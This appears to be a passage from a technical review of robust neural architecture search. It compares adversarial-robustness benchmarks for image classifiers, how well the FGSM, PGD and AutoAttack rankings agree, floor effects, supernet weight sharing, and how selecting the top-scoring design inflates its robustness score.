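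In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) used the trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, which had received 200 epochs of standard training on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (photographs in 120 classes, shrunk to 16×16 pixels). They attacked all 19,398 networks with FGSM, 40-step PGD, 100-step Auto-PGD and Square Attack, at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. Because they reused the weights, they needed compute only for the attacks.

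For *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had to train every design themselves, using 50 epochs of adversarial training with 7-step PGD, a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They trained each design on the same three datasets with three random seeds, producing about 58,000 trained networks. One seed on one dataset took 350 GPUs about 34 hours, and the whole benchmark took about 107,000 GPU hours. They then measured clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and PGD-20 at budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

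The total is about 1.8 GPU hours per network, which is low for adversarial training because the schedule was short and the networks in this space are small. Fifty epochs with eight gradient computations per image in each epoch come to 400 computations per image, twice the 200 in a standard 200-epoch run. At this rate, a search that trained 1,000 candidates once each would need about 1,800 GPU hours, or 11 weeks on a single GPU. Larger networks with longer schedules take far more GPU time.

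### How far the two sets of rankings agree

Wu and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 rankings from the two benchmarks using Spearman's ρ. Both attacks in the table have a budget of 8/255.

| Score after standard training | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | FGSM accuracy after adversarial training | PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
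| FGSM | 0.898 | 0.931 | 0.937 |
| PGD | 0.313 | 0.371 | 0.382 |

The two benchmarks' rankings are almost the same by clean accuracy and close by FGSM accuracy, but they have little in common by PGD accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that a design that looks robust after standard training may not be robust after adversarial training.

The last column is the relevant one for a search whose winner will be adversarially trained. Of the three scores measured after standard training, clean accuracy best predicts PGD accuracy after adversarial training, at 0.970, and PGD accuracy predicts it worst. Attacking the standard-trained networks therefore made the prediction worse, especially with the stronger attack.

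These correlations cover the whole search space, including many designs that are poor by any measure, so they can hide disagreement about the best ones. When Wu and colleagues ranked their networks by clean and by robust accuracy, the two rankings matched well among the weaker designs but less well near the top. They also compared the ten designs in each benchmark with the highest average accuracy under FGSM and PGD, and found clearly different sets. The top ten in their own benchmark mostly have 3×3 convolutions, except on the fourth connection, which is usually a skip.

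Despite these differences, the two kinds of training seem to favour one feature in common. Jung and colleagues looked at the 408 designs with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. The most robust of these also have no convolution on the fourth connection, which joins the cell's input directly to its output, and most of them have their convolutions one after the other.

### The floor effect

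A floor effect may explain the low PGD correlation. When nearly all the scores are at the bottom of the scale, small chance differences decide their order. Feng and colleagues point out that the standard-trained networks have accuracies near zero under PGD at 8/255. They call such data "not informative" and recommend using the benchmark only with weak attacks.

Suppose two networks have true accuracies under attack of 0.10% and 0.15%. On a test set of 10,000 images, they should get about 10 and 15 right. The chance error in each count is roughly its square root, so the error in the gap between them is about 5 images, as large as the expected gap. The worse network therefore scores higher about one time in six. Retraining both networks from different random weights would add more error. At accuracies around 50%, the chance error in each count is larger, about 50 images, but the networks can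 differ by hundreds or thousands.

The floor can also systematically favour the wrong networks. The search space includes a design with the zero operation on all six connections, which gives the same answer for every image. This design would score 10% on CIFAR-10 even under attack, so it would rank first if every other network scored lower. Networks whose gradients mislead PGD can also keep a few correct answers that a better attack would remove.

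Most of the disagreement behind the drop to 0.382 is already there before the training changes, since PGD accuracy after standard training correlates only weakly even with other scores of the same trained networks, at 0.487 with FGSM accuracy and 0.322 with clean accuracy.

A rough bound is possible as well. If random error affects one ranking, it multiplies all of that ranking's correlations by the same factor k, which lies between 0 and 1. The correlation of 0.487 with FGSM means that k is at least 0.487, since no correlation can exceed 1 once the noise is gone. The noise-free correlation between the two PGD rankings would then be at most

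0.382 / 0.487 ≈ 0.78

On this estimate, noise could explain a fall from 0.78 to 0.38, but not the whole gap between 0.38 and FGSM's 0.931, so some of the disagreement would be real. The bound assumes that the errors in the FGSM and PGD scores are independent, which is doubtful because both attacks used the same trained weights and test images. Shared errors would raise the 0.487 and make the bound too strict. The two benchmarks also used different versions of PGD, one with 40 steps and the other with 20, which may explain a little of the difference.

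Results on the other datasets also suggest a large share of noise. Jung and colleagues found that FGSM rankings on the three datasets correlate positively, while rankings under the stronger attacks have correlations near zero or even below it. After adversarial training, Wu and colleagues found that designs rank much the same on all three datasets by average robust accuracy. A real advantage of one design over another should usually carry over from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, and random error should not. (The negative correlations are harder to explain this way, because pure noise would give values around zero.)

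### What smaller budgets suggest

A smaller perturbation budget raises the networks' accuracy above zero without weakening the attack method. At ε = 1/255, the best standard-trained network on CIFAR-10 keeps 58.85% accuracy under PGD, and the best under Auto-PGD keeps 54.02%. These accuracies are far enough above zero to distinguish between designs, even under a 100-step attack.

The most accurate designs are far from the most robust at a budget of 1/255, where the floor has no effect. When Jung and colleagues ran a local search on clean accuracy, the winners averaged 94.65% on clean images, almost the maximum in the space, but only 41.17% under PGD and 18.74% under Auto-PGD at that budget. After adversarial training, however, robust accuracy follows clean accuracy closely. This suggests a real difference between the two kinds of training that the noise at 8/255 does not fully explain.

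A direct test would correlate PGD accuracy at 1/255 after standard training with PGD accuracy at 8/255 after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues report correlations between the benchmarks only at 8/255, but both datasets are public, so the calculation would need no further training. A high correlation would mean that the floor caused most of the mismatch between the benchmarks and that attacking with a small budget fixes it. If the correlation were low, standard-trained candidates would be the wrong ones to attack at any budget when the selected architecture will be adversarially trained.

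When a search scores standard-trained candidates at the usual budget of 8/255, FGSM leaves enough accuracy to separate them, but some of the images that survive it have adversarial examples that PGD would find. PGD misses fewer adversarial examples, but it leaves too little accuracy to rank the candidates. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) tested its standard-trained networks with FGSM alone and used PGD-20 only on those with adversarial training. This avoids reporting near-zero accuracies, but it doesn't show how much of the standard-trained networks' apparent robustness would survive an attack with more steps.

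One solution is to reduce the attack budget, but the design that best resists changes of 1/255 may not be the one that best resists changes of 8/255. The other is adversarial training. Wu and colleagues grouped their designs by the number of connections set to zero and picked the most robust in each group. These networks had the following accuracies under PGD at 8/255.

| Connections set to zero | PGD accuracy |
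|---|---|
| 0 | 48.26% |
| 1 | 47.98% |
| 2 | 47.11% |
| 3 | 44.42% |
| 4 | 31.91% |

Adversarial training removes the floor effect, so the strong attack easily separates good designs from bad ones. But the top two networks differ by only 0.28 points, and with 10,000 test images the chance error in each accuracy is about 0.5 points. A search may therefore still not identify the single best design.

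### RobNet and scores from a supernet

Training every candidate adversarially takes too much computation for most searches, so many use a supernet. The best-known example is RobNet, from *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Each of 14 connections in its search space could have a 3×3 separable convolution (which needs less computation than a standard convolution), a skip, both or neither, which gives about 270 million designs.

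For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the program randomly switched off some operations in the supernet. It then attacked the remaining subnetwork with 7-step PGD and updated the shared weights on the perturbed images. The subnetwork changed from batch to batch, so the attacks were never tailored to one design for long.

Guo and colleagues then drew 1,000 designs at random. Each inherited its weights from the supernet and was finetuned with three more epochs of adversarial training. Finally, they attacked every network with PGD on held-out images and used the remaining accuracy as its score. Most designs scored close to the average of 50.3%, but a considerable number scored far below it.

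The finetuning greatly raised robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues explain that supernet training has to maintain the performance of all the designs at once, which holds each one back. Three epochs of finetuning adapt the shared weights to a network's own connections. For 1,000 candidates, this adds 3,000 epochs of adversarial training, compared with 50,000 if each candidate had the 50 epochs that Wu and colleagues used. The saving is still large after adding the supernet's own training.

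Finetuning can raise candidates' scores without improving their ranking. It helps the search only if sharing weights hurts some designs more than others and the extra epochs correct the difference. Guo and colleagues show how much the scores rose, but they don't compare the ranking before or after finetuning with the ranking after full separate training. They assume that a supernet ranks candidates nearly correctly, relying on other researchers' earlier work on clean accuracy.

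This was less of a risk for their purpose than for an ordinary search. They wanted to know which features robust designs share, so they compared the 300 highest scorers with the 300 lowest. A simple linear classifier could tell the two groups apart from their connections with 98.7% accuracy on the data used to fit it, and nearly every connection counted in favour of robustness. Errors in individual scores largely cancel out in a comparison of groups that size, but not in a search that keeps only one winner.

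However, an error that affects all sparse designs alike would not cancel. If sparse designs perform worse with shared weights because those weights were trained alongside connections that the designs lack, dense designs would look more robust than they are. The only check comes from a few designs that Guo and colleagues chose based on these findings and trained separately. RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large reached 48.32%, 49.13% and 49.44% accuracy under PGD-20, all above the 47.93% of DenseNet-121, a hand-designed, densely connected network. These results fit the pattern from the supernet, but the three RobNets also increase in size from 4.41 to 6.89 million weights, which could explain their order equally well.

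### Do inherited weights preserve the ranking?

The evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) trained a supernet based on the ResNet family of image classifiers. It sampled subnetworks at random, much as RobNet does, but taught them to imitate the largest one. Of 2,000 subnetworks tested without finetuning, even the most accurate was about 13 points below a separately trained ResNet-50, both on clean images and under PGD.

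Mousavi and colleagues got much better results by changing the order of training. They first trained the largest network, then let the width of the layers vary, then the depth as well, and finally the number of internal channels. With this schedule, the best subnetwork reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% under PGD-20 with no further training, compared with 84.7% and 52.6% for the separately trained ResNet-50. So weight sharing need not reduce robustness, but the quality of inherited weights depends heavily on how the supernet was trained. They measured how high the subnetworks scored, but did not retrain a sample separately to see whether their ranking held. *Tiny Adversarial Mulit-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* also trains its supernet in stages, sampling whole blocks first and then blocks and channels together.

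The attack used to train the supernet also matters. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) tested whether FGSM could replace 7-step PGD, using 200 randomly chosen designs. When FGSM was used for both training and scoring, the supernet's scores no longer correlated with the PGD-based evaluation. The scores remained usable when the supernet was trained with PGD and FGSM was used only for scoring. FGSM probably works poorly for training because it can teach a network to resist one large step but not several small ones, and the supernet passes that weakness on to every candidate. It is therefore safer to use a faster attack for scoring than for training.

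Feng and colleagues compared the design that a supernet finally selects with one chosen by a score that needs no training. They trained a supernet for the DARTS space adversarially, which took 6.3 GPU days, and spent another 2.2 scoring random designs with the shared weights. The training-free score took 0.017 GPU days. They then gave both chosen designs full adversarial training from scratch. The supernet's choice reached 84.34% clean accuracy and 50.79% under PGD-20, and the other design reached 83.67% and 52.00%. The 8.5 GPU days of adversarial weight sharing did not produce a visibly more robust network, though one design from each method is little evidence, especially since the training-free score led to 52.75% in another of their experiments.

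No study has yet scored many designs with a supernet, trained the same designs separately, attacked both sets with the same method and correlated the rankings. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues already contains the separately trained half of this comparison for 6,466 designs, so one adversarially trained supernet for that space would be enough to complete it. Until someone does this for several ways of training the supernet, the claim that inherited weights preserve the ranking by robustness is an extrapolation from clean accuracy.

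### Should a search score candidates without adversarial training?

Researchers disagree about whether to use standard or adversarial training, even when they have the compute for both. Supporters of standard training argue that it shows what the architecture itself contributes. Jung and colleagues argue that training all designs the same way makes them comparable, and they present their benchmark as a complement to research on adversarial training. Among their 408 designs with the same number of weights, accuracy averaged over all attacks and budgets ranges from 21% to 40%. Neither size nor a special defence can explain this difference, which suggests that the architecture's contribution can be large.

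The argument for a common scheme doesn't favour standard training, though. Wu and colleagues used adversarial training for every design, so the differences in their benchmark are due to architecture just as much. Neither kind of training is neutral. Standard training measures how a design behaves when nothing rewards robustness, while adversarial training measures how much robustness it can learn.

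Adversarial training arguably leaves little for a robustness score to add. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, accuracy under PGD correlates with clean accuracy at 0.985, so searching that space for robust designs is largely the same as searching for accurate ones. After standard training, however, attacks at small budgets identify designs that ranking by clean accuracy would miss.

In practice, however, someone who expects attacks at 8/255 will almost certainly train the final network adversarially, since a standard-trained one would be nearly useless under PGD. Wu and colleagues note that, for the same reason, papers on robust architecture search usually report results after adversarial training. An architecture's advantage before adversarial training is therefore of no use if it disappears afterwards.

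The search by Valentim and colleagues, which scored candidates after standard training, gives some support to this objection. Among networks without a specialised defence, the ones it found resisted attacks best. Adversarial training made them more robust, but they did not match other searched designs under every type of attack considered. Valentim and colleagues say that the relation between robustness after standard training and robustness after adversarial training needs further study.

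Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, however, so some users will decide against it. The most robust network in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues has 79.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best standard-trained network in the same space has 94.68%. The shorter schedule may explain part of the gap, but a loss anywhere near 15 points is hard to accept for a system that rarely faces attacks. For such a system, the robustness of standard-trained networks is the right thing to measure, at an attack budget small enough that their scores still differ.

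The choice therefore depends mainly on how the selected architecture will be trained. If it will get standard training, the search should attack standard-trained candidates with a strong attack at a small budget. If it will get adversarial training, attacks on standard-trained candidates predict the final ranking poorly, and clean accuracy predicts it better in the one search space where anyone has checked. A search in that space could shortlist designs by clean accuracy and adversarially train only those. At about 1.8 GPU hours each, training 20 shortlisted designs would take about 37 GPU hours, compared with roughly 12,000 for all 6,466.

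## Choosing the attack, and how far attacks agree

Searches that attack their candidate architectures directly mostly use FGSM or PGD with a small number of steps. Others test every candidate on adversarial images made in advance by attacking other networks. FGSM and PGD lead to nearly the same choice among adversarially trained candidates in the one search space where researchers have compared them. But a candidate with standard training can be almost the best in the space under FGSM and still misclassify most images under a stronger attack.

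### Attacks on the candidate itself

FGSM's only setting is the budget. PGD also has a number of steps, and each step takes as much computation as all of FGSM. The extra steps help the attacker most when the gradient changes direction within the budget. If the gradient stays the same throughout, a single full-size step already reaches the worst point. PGD starts from a random point, so unlike FGSM, it can give slightly different scores when run twice on the same candidate.

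Some researchers choose FGSM for reasons other than its speed. Valentim and colleagues used it on their standard-trained candidates even though they expected it to overestimate robustness. They wanted to avoid a floor effect, in which all candidates score near zero and evolution has no differences to select on.

### Images prepared on other networks

In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues attacked four hand-designed networks (DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet and VGG-16) before their search began and kept the 9,791 altered images that fooled them. The search then tested every candidate on this set, which takes one forward pass per image and no gradients. They wanted to speed up the search and avoid favouring networks that resist only one kind of attack. Kotyan and Vargas likewise tested every candidate on their 2,812 stored images.

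But such images exploit the weak points of the networks they came from. Take the earlier classifier with two inputs and the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moved the point (0.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.5) and changed its class. Suppose a search stores the altered point and uses it to test a candidate with the score 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. The candidate's score rises from 0.2 at the original point to 0.3 at the stored one, so it passes the test. However, FGSM run on the candidate itself would move the original point to (0.4, 0.3), where the score is −0.3 and the class is wrong. The two classifiers are equally fragile, since the attack can lower either score by 0.5, but only the first misclassifies the stored point.

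Testing on prepared images therefore measures transfer, which is how often an attack on one network also fools another. A candidate may pass only because it differs from the networks used to make the images, so a search can raise scores by proposing unusual designs. Valentim and colleagues consider such scores insufficient compared with attacking each candidate directly.

The mix of images in the set also affects the score. In RoCo-NAS, 69% of the images came from attacks on LeNet and VGG-16, presumably because those networks were easier to fool. About two thirds came from attacks that change at most ten pixels by any amount, rather than every pixel slightly. The score therefore depends mainly on how well few-pixel attacks on two older networks transfer to the candidate.

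Even so, it seems to carry some information about the candidate's own weak points. When Geraeinejad and colleagues searched only for accurate and compact networks, the top network classified 75.77% of the prepared images correctly. With robustness as a further objective, the figure was 82.15%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 92.80% to 95.80%, and the networks grew, so part of the gain may be unrelated to robustness. A comparison of two networks with similar computation is more convincing, though it covers only one pair. Under PGD, the network from the robust search had 56.56% accuracy and the other had 50.96%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that fools the network, the figures were 33.78% and 26.55%.

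Prepared images are useful as an additional test because they don't depend on the candidate's gradients, so gradient masking cannot make them fail. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) supplements six attacks on its own networks with a transfer attack that uses FGSM images made on a model from RobustBench.

### What published searches used

The table below shows how each search scored its candidates and which attacks its main results used. Many entries come from the survey by Gambella and colleagues, which lists only headline figures, so the original papers may contain more tests.

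| Search | What scored the candidates | Attacks in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| NERO-Net (2026) | FGSM | FGSM, PGD-20, AutoAttack |
| RobNet | PGD after brief finetuning | PGD-20, PGD-100 |
| Liu and Jin | One of several attacks, chosen at random | PGD with 7 steps |
| ARNAS | Loss on attacked images | PGD-20 |
| RNAS | Similarity of outputs on clean and attacked images | FGSM, PGD-20 |
| WsrNAS | Estimated robustness at several attack strengths | FGSM |
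| RoCo-NAS | Images prepared on four other networks | FGSM, PGD and three others |
| AdvRush | Smoothness of the loss, without an attack | PGD-20, PGD-100 |
| RACL | Estimate of how fast the output can change, without an attack | PGD-100 |
| REASON | CLEVER, a robustness estimate that uses no particular attack | FGSM, PGD-100 |
| Feng and colleagues (2025) | Score from an untrained network | PGD-20 |

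PGD is the most common attack in the right-hand column, often with more steps than a search could practically run on every candidate. When a search scored candidates with FGSM or PGD, this final test is a stronger attack than the one used for scoring, but it still follows the gradient in much the same way.

The results in such a table are hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, Gambella and colleagues report 67.20% accuracy for WsrNAS under FGSM and 55.32% for RACL under PGD-100. The most robust design in Wu and colleagues' benchmark of adversarially trained networks has 69.8% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255, 53.7% under FGSM at 8/255 and 48.2% under PGD at 8/255. Changing the attack and the budget can thus change a single network's accuracy by more than the 11.88-point gap between WsrNAS and RACL.

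### Different attacks with the same name

Two attacks called PGD can also differ in strength at the same budget. An attack with budget ε can move each value within a range 2ε wide. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, PGD takes 20 steps of ε/8, a total of 2.5ε, so it can cross this range from any starting point. Jung and colleagues used the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks, which give 40 steps of ε/30, a total of only 1.33ε. With a random start, about a third of the values begin too far from a given end of the range to reach it. Jung and colleagues also describe their PGD as pushing each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which is harder than causing just any error.

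*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* uses more extreme PGD settings, with a budget of 0.35, about eleven times the usual 8/255, but only ten steps of 2/255. Together the steps can change a pixel by at most 0.078, less than a quarter of the budget, so the final image depends heavily on the random start. A larger budget would not make this attack much better at finding the most damaging change. To interpret a PGD score, a reader needs the number and size of the steps as well as the budget.

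### Agreement over the whole search space

Wu and colleagues measured how closely the scores within each benchmark agree, using Spearman's ρ over all 6,466 designs on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Pair of scores | After adversarial training | After standard training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 0.998 | 0.487 |
| Clean and FGSM | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Clean and PGD | 0.985 | 0.322 |

After adversarial training, FGSM and PGD rank the designs almost identically, probably because this training makes the loss change more evenly around each image, so the gradient at the image remains accurate further away. FGSM still overestimates robustness, but by similar amounts for different designs. Wu and colleagues tested five designs, from dense to very sparse, at 3/255. PGD accuracy ranged from 45% to 69%, but it was only 0.3 to 0.6 points below FGSM accuracy for each design.

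After standard training, the FGSM ranking is much closer to the ranking by clean accuracy than to the PGD ranking. At this budget, an FGSM score therefore adds little information to clean accuracy. Some of the disagreement with PGD is noise from the floor effect. But Jung and colleagues also compared rankings across budgets, and found that rankings from the same attack at different budgets agree more than rankings from different attacks. They suggest that architectures differ in which attacks they are susceptible to.

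The value of 0.998 is weaker evidence than it looks, because FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient. If a network's gradients make one attack less effective, they will often do the same to the other, and the two scores would then agree but be too high. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it gives a more independent check. Wu and colleagues ran it on the same five designs, and it ranked them in the same order as PGD. For the four denser designs, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. For the sparsest, accuracy was 44.27% under Square Attack and 45.28% under PGD, so PGD missed some adversarial images that Square Attack found.

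Five designs with such different accuracies are easy to rank, so this result is little evidence about designs with similar accuracies. AutoAttack would be a better test. Wu and colleagues report running it on every design at 8/255, but their paper gives no AutoAttack accuracies or correlations, even in the appendix of additional experiments. Their interactive web page also shows FGSM and PGD. Their published results therefore show that FGSM can replace PGD in this search space, but not whether it can replace AutoAttack.

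### Searches on standard-trained networks

Jung and colleagues ran four search methods on their benchmark, because correlations describe the whole space and a search only has to find one good design. The score was either clean accuracy or FGSM accuracy at 1/255. Each run could query up to 300 designs, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

Local search did best. The last column below shows how much local search guided by FGSM improved on the clean-accuracy search, as a share of the possible improvement.

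| Test at ε = 1/255 | Guided by clean accuracy | Guided by FGSM | Best in the space | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.95% | 69.10% | 69.24% | 97% |
| PGD | 41.17% | 48.27% | 58.85% | 40% |
| Auto-PGD | 18.74% | 23.18% | 54.02% | 13% |
| Square Attack | 69.59% | 69.47% | 73.61% | none |

The FGSM-guided search achieved nearly all of the possible gain under FGSM, but less than half under PGD and about an eighth under Auto-PGD. Under Square Attack, its designs did slightly worse than those from the clean-accuracy search. Jung and colleagues conclude that searching with an FGSM score improves robustness to all the attacks, which holds for the three gradient attacks but not consistently for Square Attack.

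FGSM accuracy was still a better basis for choosing designs than clean accuracy. The designs it selected gained 4.44 points under Auto-PGD and 7.10 under PGD, and lost only 0.79 points of clean accuracy. Among the search methods, those that reached higher FGSM accuracy also reached higher Auto-PGD accuracy. BANANAS, which trains a neural network to predict promising designs, was at the lower end, with averages of 66.35% under FGSM and 20.72% under Auto-PGD, compared with 69.10% and 23.18% for local search. Even the designs with higher FGSM scores were far below the best Auto-PGD result.

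The size of the shortfall is harder to determine, because the best values in the table may belong to different networks. Jung and colleagues do not identify the design that scores 54.02% under Auto-PGD or give its clean accuracy, which must be at least 54.02%. Its PGD accuracy can't exceed the maximum of 58.85%, so its PGD and Auto-PGD accuracies differ by at most 4.83 points. The average difference for the FGSM-guided designs is 25 points, so the best design under Auto-PGD is evidently a different kind of network from the ones FGSM selects.

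The design with the highest Auto-PGD accuracy could be an accurate network that an FGSM-guided search misses. It could also have a clean accuracy of around 60% and resist small changes because its output responds only weakly to the input. Then few users would want it, and the 31-point gap would greatly exaggerate the harm from using FGSM. A fairer reference would be the highest Auto-PGD accuracy among designs with, say, at least 93% clean accuracy. The dataset contains both accuracies for every design, so anyone can look this up without training or attacking a network.

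### Searches on adversarially trained networks

Wu and colleagues ran similar searches on their benchmark, with up to 150 queries and again 100 runs. They scored candidates by clean accuracy, or by robust accuracy under FGSM or PGD at 8/255. The reference in the last row is the design with the highest robust accuracy averaged over both attacks and both budgets.

| Local search guided by | Clean accuracy | PGD at 3/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
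|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.6% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Reference design | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |

FGSM and PGD gave the same averages on every measure, to the precision Wu and colleagues report. Even the search that ignored robustness came within 0.4 points of the reference at 8/255. The search method made a larger difference than the attack. With either attack as its score, random search reached 47.1% under PGD at 8/255, a full point below local search.

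Wu and colleagues point out that searching on robust accuracy finds more robust designs than searching on clean accuracy, but for local search this is true only at the budget used in the score, 8/255. Under PGD, the designs found by searching on robust accuracy are 0.3 points better at 8/255 and 0.3 points worse at 3/255. Clean accuracy would therefore have been the slightly better score here for a user who expects changes smaller than 8/255.

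How much computation FGSM saves depends on how candidates get their weights. In this benchmark, adversarial training takes about 40 million forward and backward passes per design. Running PGD-20 on 10,000 test images adds 400,000 passes, or about 1%. A search that trains each candidate this way therefore saves little computation by replacing PGD-20 with FGSM. If candidates inherit their weights from a supernet instead, they skip this training, and FGSM's twentyfold saving on the attack is worthwhile.

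### Agreement among the best candidates

A larger example shows how much disagreement about the best designs a high correlation can hide. Suppose a strong attack ranks 100 designs from 1 to 100. A proxy gives the same ranking except that it reverses the top ten, so the best design comes tenth and the tenth-best comes first. The rank differences in the top ten are 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and all the others are zero. The squares add up to 330, so

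ρ = 1 − 6 × 330 / (100 × 9,999) ≈ 0.998

Wu and colleagues found the same value for FGSM and PGD. Yet the search would select the tenth-best design, and the proxy would misorder every pair among the ten best. ρ stays high because both rankings place the 90 weaker designs below those ten.

The effect persists in a larger space. With 6,466 designs, a proxy could order the best 800 at random and still reach a ρ of about 0.998. Therefore, ρ alone cannot show that FGSM distinguishes between designs in the best eighth. The searches provide better evidence, since FGSM-guided local search came within 0.1 points of the reference.

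A more direct measure is top-k overlap, the share of the k best designs under the strong attack that are also among the proxy's k best:

overlap at k = (number of designs in both top-k lists) / k

In the example with 100 designs, it has these values:

| k | Designs in both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

The right k depends on how the search uses the proxy. If the search keeps one design, only k = 1 matters. If it passes the top ten to a stronger attack, this proxy is adequate, because the best design is always among them. The top-k lists of two unrelated rankings of n designs would overlap by k/n on average, which is 10% for the top ten of 100 designs and 0.15% for the top ten of 6,466.

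Top-ten lists from two attacks can overlap little even when the designs on them are almost equally robust. Near the top of the adversarially trained benchmark, many designs may differ by less than the chance error of about 0.5 points in each accuracy. Even two measurements with the same attack would then produce different top-ten lists. Wu and colleagues trained every design with three random seeds, so the overlap between the PGD rankings from two seeds would show how much agreement is possible. If the FGSM and PGD rankings overlapped nearly as much, using FGSM as a proxy for PGD would lose almost nothing.

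Another useful measure is how much accuracy under the strong attack is lost by selecting an architecture with the proxy. For FGSM-guided local search, the loss is about 0.1 points under PGD in the adversarially trained benchmark and up to 31 points under Auto-PGD in the standard-trained one. The second loss could be much smaller if the best design in that benchmark is an inaccurate one. Neither group reports top-k overlap between attacks, but both have published the accuracies needed to calculate it.

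## How search exploits the weaknesses of one attack

A design can get a high robustness score because it is robust or because the attack failed to find its adversarial examples. A search that keeps the highest scorer favours both kinds of design. Some of the attack's failures happen by chance, and most of these would disappear if someone trained and tested the network again. Others are caused by the network itself. If its gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples, the network will score just as well on new images under the same attack but still fail under a different one.

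### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose that

score = true robustness + error

where each candidate's error, apart from any overestimate that all candidates share, averages zero over repeated measurements. Before the test, every candidate is equally likely to be lucky. After it, the candidate with the highest score is more likely than the others to have had a positive error.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let W be the candidate with the highest score and B the candidate that is truly the most robust. Then

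score(W) − true(W) ≥ score(W) − true(B) ≥ score(B) − true(B)

The left inequality holds because B is at least as robust as W, and the right one because W scored at least as high as B. The test doesn't affect which candidate is B, so B's error averages zero. W's error therefore averages zero or more.

How much the winner's score overstates its robustness depends on how far apart the candidates are. If three designs differ in true robustness by steps of half a point, and each is tested with an independent chance error of half a point, the best design scores highest 73% of the time and the winner's score is on average 0.27 points too high. These values follow from a table that Smith and Winkler (2007) published to correct their article, where they had given less than half that excess. If the three designs are equally robust, the excess is 0.42 points.

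A search can overstate the winning architecture's robustness and still choose the best one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing among treatments in experiments, notes that the loss from a bad choice depends only on which option someone selects, not on its estimated value. It therefore expects the raw estimates to do well at picking the winner, even though they exaggerate its value. In an architecture search, an inflated score misleads anyone who quotes it, but the search loses robustness only if it passed over a more robust design.

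### The best of 1,000 candidates

A normal model gives the size of both effects. In this model, scores and true robustness are jointly normal across the candidates, with correlation ρ. A candidate that scores s standard deviations above the mean score has an expected true robustness ρs standard deviations above the mean robustness. The formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put the expected maximum of 1,000 independent normal draws at about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring of 1,000 independent candidates therefore has an expected true robustness about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean at ρ = 0.5, and 3.1 at ρ = 0.95.

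The values below express this as accuracy, in percentage points above the average candidate. They assume that true robustness has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and that the errors are independent of it.

| ρ | Winner's score | Winner's true robustness | Most robust candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

The real share of the winner's apparent lead is ρ², because the errors also spread the scores out, so at ρ = 0.5 only a quarter of the lead is real. Improving the attack can help more than enlarging the search. The best of ten candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfectly accurate score applied to ten candidates would do almost as well as a score with ρ = 0.5 applied to 1,000.

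*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a model of this kind on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better, a procedure that resembles local search over architectures. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite remained on other questions. The normal formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.064, but overestimated it when a few rewrites had extreme effects.

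In their model, such a search can also make the design worse. A neighbouring design that is worse than the current one by one standard error still scores higher about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured difference is on average 1.5 standard errors too favourable, and the log records an improvement. If every proposal is slightly harmful and the search draws new test items each time, performance drifts down while each accepted step looks like a gain. Scoring more neighbours per step speeds up the drift, and using more test items slows it.

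### Where the normal model fails

A larger search can hurt when a few candidates have very large errors, although it never does in the normal model as long as ρ is positive.

In a hypothetical search over 1,000 candidates, ten, spread at random over the true robustness ranking, have gradients that defeat the attack. These ten get the highest scores, and the attack ranks the other 990 perfectly. The rank correlation between score and true robustness is still about 0.98. Under the normal model, that correlation would put the winner's expected robustness 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. But the winner is one of the ten, so on average it is no more robust than a random candidate.

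Larger searches are also more likely to find such a design. If one design in 1,000 defeats the attack, a search that scores 100 random designs has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a search that scores 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Local and evolutionary searches then explore that design's neighbours, which may share the flaw.

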